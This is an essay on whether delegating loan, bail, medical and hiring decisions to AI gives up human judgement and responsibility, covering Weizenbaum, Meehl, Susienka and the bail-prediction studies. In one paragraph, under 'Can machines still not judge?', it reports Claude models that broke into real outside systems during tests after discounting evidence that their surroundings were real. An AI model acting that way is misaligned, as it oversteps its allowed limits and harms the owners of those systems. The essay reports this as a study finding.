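# Does delegating decisions to AI hand human judgement to a machine treated as infallible?

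## What the charge says and how it can be tested

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence and older statistical software to decide who gets a loan, who gets an interview and which patient a doctor sees first. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What is ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), credits such systems with quicker and more consistent decisions, made on criteria that an organisation can audit and improve.

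Critics say that decisions, and responsibility for them, are passing from people to machines whose answers nobody questions. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic irresponsibility*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, argues that AI erodes judgement, and that this blurs or even removes people's sense of responsibility. Judgement here means deciding what to believe or do when no rule settles the matter, and being answerable for the result.

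### Four claims in one

The charge combines four claims: people hand decisions to machines, responsibility moves with those decisions, people treat the machines as infallible, and the result is harmful. Each claim can be true while the others are false, though it is easy to assume that one implies the next.

The first part of the charge is that people delegate decisions to AI, which means letting a system make, or in practice settle, a decision that a person would otherwise have made. An automatic process doesn't count if it only applies a decision a person has already made. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. The payment system turns other cards away, but a person made that decision. A lettings platform does count if its software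 weighs an applicant's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease, because the outcome depends on an evaluation that no person carried out.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define delegation more narrowly, as adopting an AI's recommendation into a consequential decision with limited checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than the person would otherwise have given it. They conclude that there is too little evidence to say how widespread this is, since most studies measure people's intentions or self-reported use. Because the narrow definition includes carelessness, it excludes a bank that tests its scoring software every month and then lets it run, although that bank has surely delegated something. The broad definition covers such cases and so leaves open whether people who delegate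 also stop checking.

People can delegate a decision to software and still be responsible for it. If a British bank lets software set credit limits, for example, the law still requires the bank to provide safeguards. People can also avoid responsibility for decisions they make themselves, as when a loan officer decides to reject an applicant but tells him the computer turned him down.

Faith in the machine can be separated from both. In another of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The manager makes the decision, but if she never considers that the clock could be wrong, she is treating the machine as infallible about the facts. Conversely, a firm might well hand over thousands of small decisions to software it knows is mediocre, because the mistakes cost less than the staff.

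Delegation can do harm even when the machine is right. The law professor Thomas A. Smith considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). He argues that deference, which means adopting another's answer because of who or what gave it, is often rational in such a case, but that repeated deference across a career may wear away the capacities that human control depends on. Delegation can also happen without harm. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional. The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries a great deal about AIs that decide on loans and jobs, yet he calls AI "very, very fallible" in the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*.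 He says there that a state which put such a system at its centre would have no mechanism to correct its mistakes.

So evidence for one part of the charge does not support the rest. For example, the technology executive Tony Bader, in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), cites OECD figures showing that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025. The increase is loosely relevant to whether decisions are moving to AI, but not to the claims about responsibility, infallibility or harm.

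### Who decides on the loan

"Letting a machine decide" covers several quite different arrangements, and a loan application is enough to show them.

The system may only advise. For example, software scores a loan application, and a credit officer reads the score along with the rest of the file, then grants or refuses the loan. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

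The system may also decide unless someone objects. The ICO describes a bank whose software sets a customer's credit limit in real time, and no employee looks at the case unless the customer challenges the outcome. Much depends on who can object and whether they know about the decision. A customer is unlikely to complain if she never hears that the software considered her for a higher limit and decided against it.

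Or the system may decide alone, as when an online lender's software refuses an application and that is the end of it.

British law draws its line in a slightly different place. The ICO treats the bank's credit limits as solely automated even though the customer has a right to challenge them, because human involvement has to come before the decision takes effect. The difference between the two cases still matters for judgement, since a challenge at least gives somebody an occasion to exercise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out a similar gradation for software that carries out tasks in many steps, ranking such agents by the role left to the user. At one end, the user is an operator who does the high-level planning. Near the other end, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs permission. At the far end, the user is an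 observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

The official description of an arrangement does not settle which one is in force. A bank can have a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks the system's output or makes the final decision, and still have nobody who really decides. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) states that the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight. In one example from Bader's World Economic Forum article, a credit officer approves the final decision, but the system has already determined what deserves her attention and which option she sees first.

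This slippage seems common, at least in hiring. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. These employers did not realise it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing human review by measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted by testers (with the resulting action blocked before it does any damage). If the approvals are a formality, the system has more autonomy than the policy states. Under the ICO's criteria, the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, training in the system's limits, and a look at the relevant data,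 in every case and not only in spot checks.

Incentives also matter. Smith mentions institutions that require a justification only from those who depart from a recommendation. An officer who must write a memo when she overrides the system, but not when she agrees with it, is formally getting advice, but this is close to letting the system decide unless someone objects. Speed also encourages people to leave decisions to the system. Meyer (2024) notes in *Doing AI* that an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a person needs several minutes to consider one carefully.

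### Why agreement proves nothing by itself

If an officer goes along with the software 90 times out of 100, we can't tell whether she is deferring too much unless we know when the software was right.

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Two hypothetical loan officers, Ana and Ben, each handle 100 applications with the same software. Each application has a correct answer, grant or refuse, and the software gets 90 of them right.

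| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, officer follows it | 90 | 80 |
| Advice right, officer rejects it (under-reliance) | 0 | 10 |
| Advice wrong, officer follows it (over-reliance) | 0 | 10 |
| Advice wrong, officer rejects it | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement with the software | 90 | 90 |
| Correct final decisions | 100 | 80 |

Both officers agree with the software at the same rate. Ana catches all of its mistakes, while Ben misses them all and adds ten of his own by overruling it when it is right. A colleague who signed everything unread would agree 100 times and be right 90 times, doing worse than Ana but better than Ben.

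The table also doesn't show whether an officer who agrees with the software relied on it, since she may have reached the same answer on her own. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this objection to agreement rates in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Most of the studies avoid this problem by having people decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. Researchers can then count how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to the system's right one, and how often people who began with a right answer kept it despite bad advice. These counts leave out cases where the person and the system made the same mistake independently. The simpler measure in the table counts these cases as over-reliance, which is a bit unfair to the person.

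Over-reliance is also judged by outcomes, so a person can over-rely on software without being foolish. If an officer working unaided would get 75 applications right, and she cannot tell which ten of the software's answers are wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time. She will then over-rely on it in ten cases, but it is hard to see what she should have done differently, other than find a better way to spot the errors.

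People often explain such figures by two psychological tendencies, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated suggestions over contrary information, or to miss what the system did not flag. An officer shows it if she approves a loan because the score is good, despite a letter of dismissal in the file, or if she overlooks a forged payslip because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Meyer cites experiments that found aversion and others that found a preference for algorithms, so neither can safely be assumed of any given person. Both tendencies are dispositions, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance occur in particular cases, so an officer with no bias toward machines can still over-rely on one when she is tired.

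### What it is to treat a source as infallible

The more interesting version of the charge is that people who know a computer can be wrong behave as though it cannot. As a claim about what people say they believe, the charge would fail, because hardly anyone would say that a computer is never wrong. The ICO tells organisations that where software predicts things about people "there will always be a margin of error". An outsider can observe three signs that people are treating a machine as infallible.

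One is that the officer does not check the score, either leaving the file unopened or looking in it only for what supports the score. This is weak evidence on its own, because people leave many reliable things unchecked. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes calculators, clocks and maps as aids that help people do a task more reliably, and notes that people do not usually credit them with expertise or judgement. A shopkeeper who does not redo the calculator's sums is saving time, and he replaces the calculator once it gives him a wrong total.

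Another sign that an organisation treats a machine as infallible is that it makes no provision for error. People who expect mistakes prepare for them with an appeal route, a record of how each decision was made, and a person with the power to correct it. A bank that offers none of these is acting as if its software will not make mistakes. These measures also have to work. A complaints form that only runs the same software again would be weak evidence that the bank expects mistakes.

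The clearest sign that people treat a machine as infallible is probably that they trust it just as much after learning of its mistakes. This can only be tested once an error has come to light. The test is easy to pass. One bad score in a thousand is no reason to scrap a good system, but it should be a reason to look for similar errors and to take the next complaint more seriously than the last. If a series of exposed errors changes nothing, and each is dismissed as a one-off or the customer's fault, "infallible" begins to look like a literal description of how people treat the system.

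The full charge needs all three marks together. A source that people leave unchecked but drop when it fails is merely convenient.

The charge can be tested first on people and then on institutions. Experiments on reliance test people by observing what they do with advice that turns out to be wrong. For institutions, the evidence is in audits, rules of evidence, appeal procedures and responses to complaints. The results may differ. A bank's staff, for example, may privately distrust software that the bank's rules oblige them to obey. An organisation can also defend its computer's output long after individuals have reported faults, as the British Post Office did when it prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls shown by its accounting system.

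### Three positions

Critics argue that when people hand a decision to an AI system, they give up both the judgement the decision calls for and their sense of being answerable for it. They hold that calculating from data, however accurate, is not the same as exercising judgement.

Defenders of deference hold that a person who adopts a more accurate system's answer is judging well, because knowing what to trust is part of judgement. They disagree about how far to defer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out a view on which people should weigh the system's output alongside their own reasons rather than let it replace them.

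Others doubt that the machine decides very much. They point to what Meyer describes as a series of largely unspecified human decisions about what to automate, which data to use and what to do with the results. They suspect that the machine's authority lets the people who made these decisions avoid responsibility for them.

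## The view that delegation gives up human judgement

The critics' case goes back at least to 1976, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He had worked in the 1950s on a system to process the Bank of America's cheques, and in 1966 he described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what a person typed and turning them into questions. ELIZA understood nothing, but people who used it quickly became emotionally involved, which troubled Weizenbaum (Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

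### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum granted that computers can decide but denied that they can choose. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary from the Social Science Research Council, explains deciding as a computational activity that someone could in principle program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. For example, a program decides when it converts a defendant's record into a sentence, while a judge chooses when wondering whether to show the defendant mercy and able to go either way.

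One of Weizenbaum's reasons for denying computers judgement is weak. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes his objection that a computer's decision comes from logic alone and so can have only one outcome. But today's language models usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently twice. This hardly brings them closer to judgement, since a coin toss also has two possible outcomes.

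Weizenbaum had better reasons for holding that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, even where computers could do them. One is that nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise, so nobody should yet give it work that demands wisdom. He used the word "now" twice in stating this reason, which would no longer apply if someone found a way. He meant his other reason to apply permanently. A computer might reach the correct decision in some cases, he wrote, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

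Weizenbaum's reply to a hostile review, *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), helps explain what he thought was wrong with those bases. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but he argued that a computer gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence must always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs.

The reviewer, John McCarthy, ran Stanford's AI laboratory. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that people who are both deaf and blind also experience the world very differently, yet come to see it much as others do. The answer is incomplete, since deaf-blind people still have human bodies and families, but it shows that different experience is not enough to make a mind alien. Weizenbaum therefore needed to say which differences matter. Language models have made that question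 harder because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, a possibility neither man considered in this exchange.

Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed about psychotherapy by machine. Weizenbaum opposed it even if it "cured" people, and pointed out that lobotomy had "cured" people too. He feared that patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects. McCarthy replied that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, it doesn't cure anyone. He seems to be right about the word "cure". If machine therapy leaves patients with a degraded picture of themselves, it has failed by a fuller standard of health, and a trial could look for that failure. Weizenbaum also expected harm to human culture at large, which no trial of individual patients would detect.

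He was already worried about responsibility in 1972, when he wrote that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and that people therefore have no basis on which to challenge it. In the book he quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt on American policymakers who prided themselves on being rational and calculated when they should have used judgement. McCarthy objected that when someone feeds bad assumptions into a program and gets bad answers, the assumptions are at fault, not rationality. His objection is partly fair, but Arendt was also criticizing the policymakers' confidence that reality could be calculated at all, and better assumptions would not have changed that.

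### Reckoning, judgement and dataism

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gave critics newer terms in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He uses "reckoning" for the calculative rationality that computers excel at, whether programmers give them explicit rules or they learn from data. He defines judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and is accountable to the situation in which someone uses it. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* likens this to phronesis, the ancient Greek term for practical wisdom.

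Suppose software reads a scan and reports a 90% chance of a tumour. That is reckoning, however good the software. A doctor who notices that the scan can't belong to her patient, because it shows a kidney he has had removed, is exercising judgement. She is checking the record against the world, whereas the software would process another patient's scan in the same way. Cantwell Smith calls judgement "dispassionate", while Weizenbaum wanted room for emotion in it. Cantwell Smith does ask for commitment, but a person can be committed to getting something right without being upset about it.

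Smith limited his claim to AI "as currently conceived", but he meant this broadly. According to *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, he ruled out reaching genuine intelligence through deep learning, the method behind today's systems, or through any successor proposed by then.

The management scholars Christine Moser, Frank den Hond and Dirk Lindebaum apply the distinction to organisations. In an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, they write that people who use judgement consider the social and historical context of a decision and draw on imagination and empathy as well as reasoning. They worry that what is "right" will come to mean the "correct" result of a calculation. For example, a manager who has to lay off ten people could use software to rank the staff by expected output. The ranking may be accurate, but if she lays off the bottom ten on that basis, she has treated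 a question about what she owes her employees as one about output.

Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021) argue in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* that managers can give up their judgement while believing they are still in charge. The abstract refers to an "illusory veneer of retaining control". They ask business schools to stop helping calculation replace judgement, and to teach more judgement across their subjects.

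Critics often call the attitude behind this "dataism", the belief that enough data settles what to do. The columnist David Brooks used the word in The New York Times in 2013 for a set of assumptions, including that people should measure whatever they can and that data filter out emotion and ideology. The media scholar José van Dijck used it in 2014 for a widespread belief that human behaviour can be objectively quantified, along with trust in the companies and agencies that collect the data. Harari made the word famous in his book *Homo Deus* (2016), where he describes dataism as something like a new religion that values everything by its contribution to data processing. These descriptions come from outsiders, and few people call themselves dataists, so it is easy to attribute the belief to someone who merely likes evidence.

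Taken literally, the view that delegation gives up human judgement is false, as bank lending shows. A bank can use data to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, but the data can't determine how many reliable borrowers it should turn away to avoid one bad loan. Susienka notes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that a bank may deliberately set its software to exclude risky borrowers even though this will also exclude some safe ones. Two banks with identical, perfect forecasts could therefore treat the same applicant differently. Someone at each bank has chosen a cut-off, whether or not they thought of it as a choice.

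### If the machine were always right

If a hospital system always reached the same verdict as the best doctors, several of the critics' arguments would lose most of their force. Critics could not say that the system lacked the wisdom its task required, at least if wisdom shows in results. Omissions in the data would matter little, since they would never lead to a wrong verdict. There would also be no mistaken scans for Cantwell Smith's doctor to catch.

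Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University, argues that handing certain high-stakes decisions to AI degrades human dignity, even if the system always reaches the same conclusion as the experts. Her argument covers decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, such as a doctor's to a patient or a judge's to a defendant.

Her argument starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect people are due simply because they are human moral agents. Someone who faces life in prison, or whose insurer won't pay for a life-saving treatment, is owed this respect. According to Susienka, giving it requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of the decision, which means endorsing it as right for this individual, in full awareness of what it will do to his life. An AI system cannot do this, and if a judge merely reports the system's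 output, nobody has done it.

She distinguishes this from the better-known responsibility gap, where no person seems fairly answerable for a harm because a machine's behaviour produced it. Her gap exists even when there is no harm. Sending every defendant to the same fair machine would not help either, because they would be treated equally but still without recognition from a judge.

One argument for this view overstates the limits of probability. Susienka writes that people deserve a judgement about their own case, not a report on people like them, and adds that probability tells us nothing about any individual case. But a surgeon who says that an operation succeeds nine times in ten gives her patient useful information about his own prospects. She learned it from people like him, as human experts generally do.

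A harder problem is how many worse decisions people should accept for the sake of recognition, which Susienka's argument doesn't settle because she assumes that the machine and the expert agree. If doctors missed tumours in five patients out of a thousand and software missed them in two, keeping the software out would leave three more patients in every thousand with a missed tumour. She allows that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and wants the public to deliberate about where to draw the line. Her own account also suggests a way to reduce these errors. A doctor could accept the software's reading of the scan and still decide on the treatment herself, and own that decision. This gets difficult if the software chooses the treatment as well and she can't follow its reasons, because it is unclear what endorsing that choice as her own would then involve.

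Susienka also worries about the people who hand decisions over. She borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that citizens need a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, and fears that they will lose it if machines decide for them. She also cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should follow it. Her examples include juries that acquit against the law and people who defied the US Fugitive Slave Act. That Act required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and a machine that applied the law without error would have enforced it.

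Den Hond and Moser similarly argue in *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* that morality and decision-making shape each other, so even error-free and unbiased AI may change people's morality. A headteacher who has to expel a pupil applies her school's standards, but in doing so she may also come to think they are too harsh. If software makes the decision, she has one less occasion to reconsider them.

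A defender of AI could reply that a perfect machine would also identify when a rule should change. The critics then have to say that people should work out their own norms even if something else would do it better. Many supporters of democracy believe this, but it is a claim about who has the right to decide, and someone who cares only about good outcomes has no reason to accept it.

### Institutions and human responsibility

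In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey make the argument about whole institutions. By an institution they mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine or law, not a particular hospital or court. They argue that institutions last because the people in them can adapt while keeping outsiders' trust. They mention the March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to cure polio and turned to birth defects and infant mortality after the vaccine succeeded. In their view, AI damages this ability because it weakens expertise, isolates people from each other, and "short-circuits" decisions by removing the moments when someone would have reflected or objected.

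Part of this argument depends on machine error. They write that AI gives an illusion of accuracy, and that staff must then do tedious work to repair its mistakes. The point about short-circuited decisions doesn't depend on error, because even if an agency's software handles every case correctly by today's rules, fewer officials will run into the cases that might have made them question those rules.

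Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions were already fragile and ineffective, and that slow and expensive ones lose people's trust. They describe a rival proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who think that AI can increase a bureaucracy's transparency and even its legitimacy. Schmitz and Bryson would require clear lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that a system works, and would keep AI out wherever it would undermine the bureaucracy's legitimacy. They want to avoid "ethics sinks", their term for arrangements in which nobody is accountable. Hartzog and Silbey answer that pressure to make money or finish quickly tends to corrupt such safeguards, and that resisting the temptations of AI indefinitely would take superhuman willpower.

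They may be right about that, but it is a forecast of how people will behave under pressure, and it is far from enough to support their conclusion that AI is "a death sentence" for civic institutions. Safeguards hold up better in some places than in others, and an argument based on the general design of AI does little to show where.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026) reports that he told AI scientists on 30 October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

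Leo's first point holds however well the machines perform, because if a court could hold an AI system liable, the company that deployed it could blame the system. In his second point, he asks for less than Susienka does. A commander who watches an automated weapon and can stop it is overseeing it, but he may never have chosen the target. Leo added that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world needs institutions to put them into practice, a hope that is hard to reconcile with Hartzog and Silbey's prediction.

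### Decisions by rule, and bad judges

Much official decision-making never involved the judgement that critics want to protect. A clerk who compares an applicant's income with a threshold exercises no judgement, so none is lost when software makes the comparison. Susienka can accept this, since she confines her claim to high-stakes decisions within particular relationships. Weizenbaum could accept it too, because he thought that computers had amplified an existing mechanistic outlook, and the policymakers Arendt described were human.

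People sometimes want impersonal treatment. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) reduced Weizenbaum's book to the argument that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, that computers can never fully understand human problems, and that it is therefore wrong to make computers deal with human affairs. He replied that the first premise is hard to apply because in voting, for instance, it is desirable to treat people as anonymous. A student may likewise prefer an examiner who doesn't know her name.

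Still, a clerk can notice that the threshold has produced an absurd result and tell a supervisor, who may act on it. An applicant can also read a written rule and dispute it. She can do little about a score from a model that nobody in the office can explain, which is the situation Weizenbaum described in 1972. Critics therefore have little reason to object to software that applies a simple published rule. They have better grounds when software replaces a caseworker with real discretion, or when an unexplained score replaces the rule.

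People who hold this view find it harder to answer the charge that human judgement is often bad. Buchanan wrote that Weizenbaum's position, pushed to extremes, makes even the worst human decision-makers better qualified than the best programs will ever be. Statistical predictions are often more accurate than those of experts. Weizenbaum himself complained of surgeons who, after years of cutting and sewing, see their patients as mere objects. Similarly, a bored magistrate who spends four minutes on a case gives the defendant a human decision but little recognition as a person.

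Susienka concedes some of this. She would let a person choose an AI judge, and finds that choice understandable for someone who has suffered biased treatment in a country with a history of applying its laws unfairly. But she fears that turning to AI means giving up on making people better at judging each other fairly, and she would rather work on that. That might be the right policy over a generation, but it is not much use to a defendant whose hearing is next week.

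Critics tend to compare machines as they are with human judgement at its best, and enthusiasts tend to do the reverse. Buchanan, more practically, suggested that to accept responsibility for a program's output, a manager must understand the basis for its decisions and remain able and willing to override it. A program that could show its reasoning would help her. An organisation that met these conditions would keep much of what the critics value while still using the computer.

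### Can machines still not judge?

The claim that machines can't decide well where no rule settles the matter has become harder to defend. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The models had no rule for choosing a line of attack that would work. Mathematics does favour reckoning, since software can check a proof but not the justice of a prison sentence. But developers also want models to exercise judgement in messier situations. OpenAI reorganised its rules for model behaviour in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

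AI systems don't reliably have judgement yet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This is quite close to what Cantwell Smith had in mind, since the models acted on the description they had been given and neglected their actual situation. But people also ignore evidence that would interrupt their work, and we usually say that they judged badly, not that they are incapable of judgement.

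Resting the case on what machines can't do therefore seems unwise. Weizenbaum took care not to, writing in his book that it would be wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers could never do something. He meant his claim about alien intelligence to hold however clever computers became.

Answerability, the other part of judgement, doesn't increase as a system becomes more capable. A hospital can switch off software that harms a patient, but the software has no licence to lose and no reputation that it cares about. Susienka says that AI systems lack the self-reflection and shared vulnerability that taking responsibility requires. She adds that even a system able to bear the moral weight would lack the obligations that people have to one another. This second argument is weaker than the first. A doctor who starts a night shift acquires duties to patients she has never met, simply by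 taking on the role. If an AI system could hold duties, a hospital could presumably give it the same role. The objection therefore depends on whether an AI system could hold duties at all, which better diagnoses wouldn't show.

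## The view that deferring to a better system is good judgement

If a court refuses to use software to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, the decision stays with the judge on duty. Defenders of deference therefore compare the software with that judge, not with a perfect one. They argue that if the software makes fewer mistakes, a judge who adopts its answer is judging well, much like a patient who trusts a good doctor over her own hunch.

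The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument" and reject it. The name is a little unfair, because the argument applies equally to a competent doctor if the software is more accurate.

### Formulas against specialists

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a specialist or a formula predicts better when both have the same information about a person and there are only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break his parole. The specialist may combine the information however she likes, while the formula follows a fixed procedure based on how similar cases turned out. Meehl concluded that the formula would never do worse than the specialist.

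In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) says the earliest study he found dates from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, and gave one point for each factor in his favour. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists. The formula's predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% for the first psychiatrist and 80% for the second. Its predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% for the first and 51% for the second. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the formula gave a prediction for everyone.

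Meehl discussed a dozen other studies, and later researchers collected more. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than specialists on average. In Recht's breakdown of their 136 comparisons, formulas led by at least five percentage points in 46%, specialists were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%, and the two were close in the rest. A formula often only matches the specialist, but that still favours the formula, because adding up points costs much less than a psychiatrist's time.

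Recht thinks this outcome follows almost by definition from the way Meehl scored predictions. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, and 70 of them would stay out of trouble. A formula that predicts "no trouble" for everyone is right 70 times. A psychiatrist with only those files can't tell which 30 would get into trouble, so whenever she predicts trouble she is more likely to be wrong than right. On average she can match the formula but not beat it. The argument assumes that the future resembles the past and that someone has counted the past cases properly.

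A specialist may know something that isn't in the file. Meehl imagined a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home. Meehl accepted that a clinician might be good at noticing such things, but he wanted to "check up on him actuarially" by counting his successes and failures too. He also limited his claim to multiple-choice questions and thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones.

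Another argument for formulas is that they give the same answer to the same case. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan complains that courts treat the same type of defendant very differently depending on the judge, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name.

Noise matters even if people are right on average. Suppose the right sentence for some crime is four years, and one judge always gives two years while another always gives six. Every sentence is two years out, even though their average is right. A formula that always gives five years is biased towards harshness, but it is only one year out. Statisticians usually measure accuracy by the average squared error, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. This is 0 + 4 = 4 for the judges and 1 + 0 = 1 for the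 formula.

Solove and Matsumi reply that inconsistency can make bias less harmful, since a formula applies its bias to everybody. In this example, defendants who would have come before the lenient judge lose three years under the formula. But a constant error is much easier to find and correct. If officials discover that the formula adds a year, they can subtract it, whereas it is hard to correct for two judges who err in opposite directions.

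### The bail study

The best-known modern study of this kind, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), examines bail in the United States. The researchers chose bail because the decision depends on predicting what a defendant will do if released. By law, the judges in their data were to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again. The researchers trained software on past cases to estimate this risk, then simulated what would have happened if courts had released the defendants with the lowest estimates.

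In simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% when courts jailed as many people as before, and courts could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no change in crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on AI and judges, that "crime" here mostly means failing to turn up in court.

The judges struggled most with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. They also seem to have paid too much attention to the current charge, releasing high-risk people charged with minor offences and jailing low-risk people charged with serious ones. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous defendants.

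The researchers also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The model captured their usual habits but left out whatever made them depart from those habits in a particular case. If the judges had been good at recognising when a case called for an exception, the model should have done worse than they did. Apparently, many of the reasons they saw for making exceptions weren't real.

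This doesn't show that the software that courts buy is better than a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs for research, while most courts that use software rely on simpler scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied one of these scores, the Public Safety Assessment, in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses nine factors about age and criminal history. On its own, it would have been wrong significantly more often than the judge about who would miss court and who would commit a new violent crime. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but language models have improved a great deal since 2024.

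Newer comparisons often favour AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pool experiments with generative AI and find that AI alone significantly outperformed people on decision tasks and roughly matched them on creative tasks. Many people in such experiments are not experts, but *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), a paper on medical decisions, reports that AI beat unaided experts in four settings, including MRI scans and ECG heart traces.

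Anyone arguing for deference therefore has to make the case separately for each system. A court can't justify relying on scores from the program it bought by citing the accuracy of a different program.

### What to do when the two disagree

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a person 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent, so neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Only the machine is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and only the person is right in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. They therefore disagree in 34% of cases, and the machine is right in 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, of those. When they disagree, the person should defer to the machine even if she feels sure, unless she is right more often when she feels sure.

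Suppose that in another class of cases the person is right 95% of the time and the machine is still right 90% of the time. Only the machine is right in 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of these cases, and only the person is right in 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%. The machine is therefore right in only about 32% of their disagreements, so the person should override it.

In general, if the machine is right with probability *m* and the person with probability *p*, the machine is right in this share of their disagreements:

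*m*(1 − *p*) / [*m*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *m*)]

The share is above one half exactly when *m* is greater than *p*. So the person should follow whichever of the two is more reliable on this kind of case, whatever their overall averages. But this rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a tumour is much worse than a false alarm, a doctor might sensibly order a biopsy whenever either she or the software suspects a tumour.

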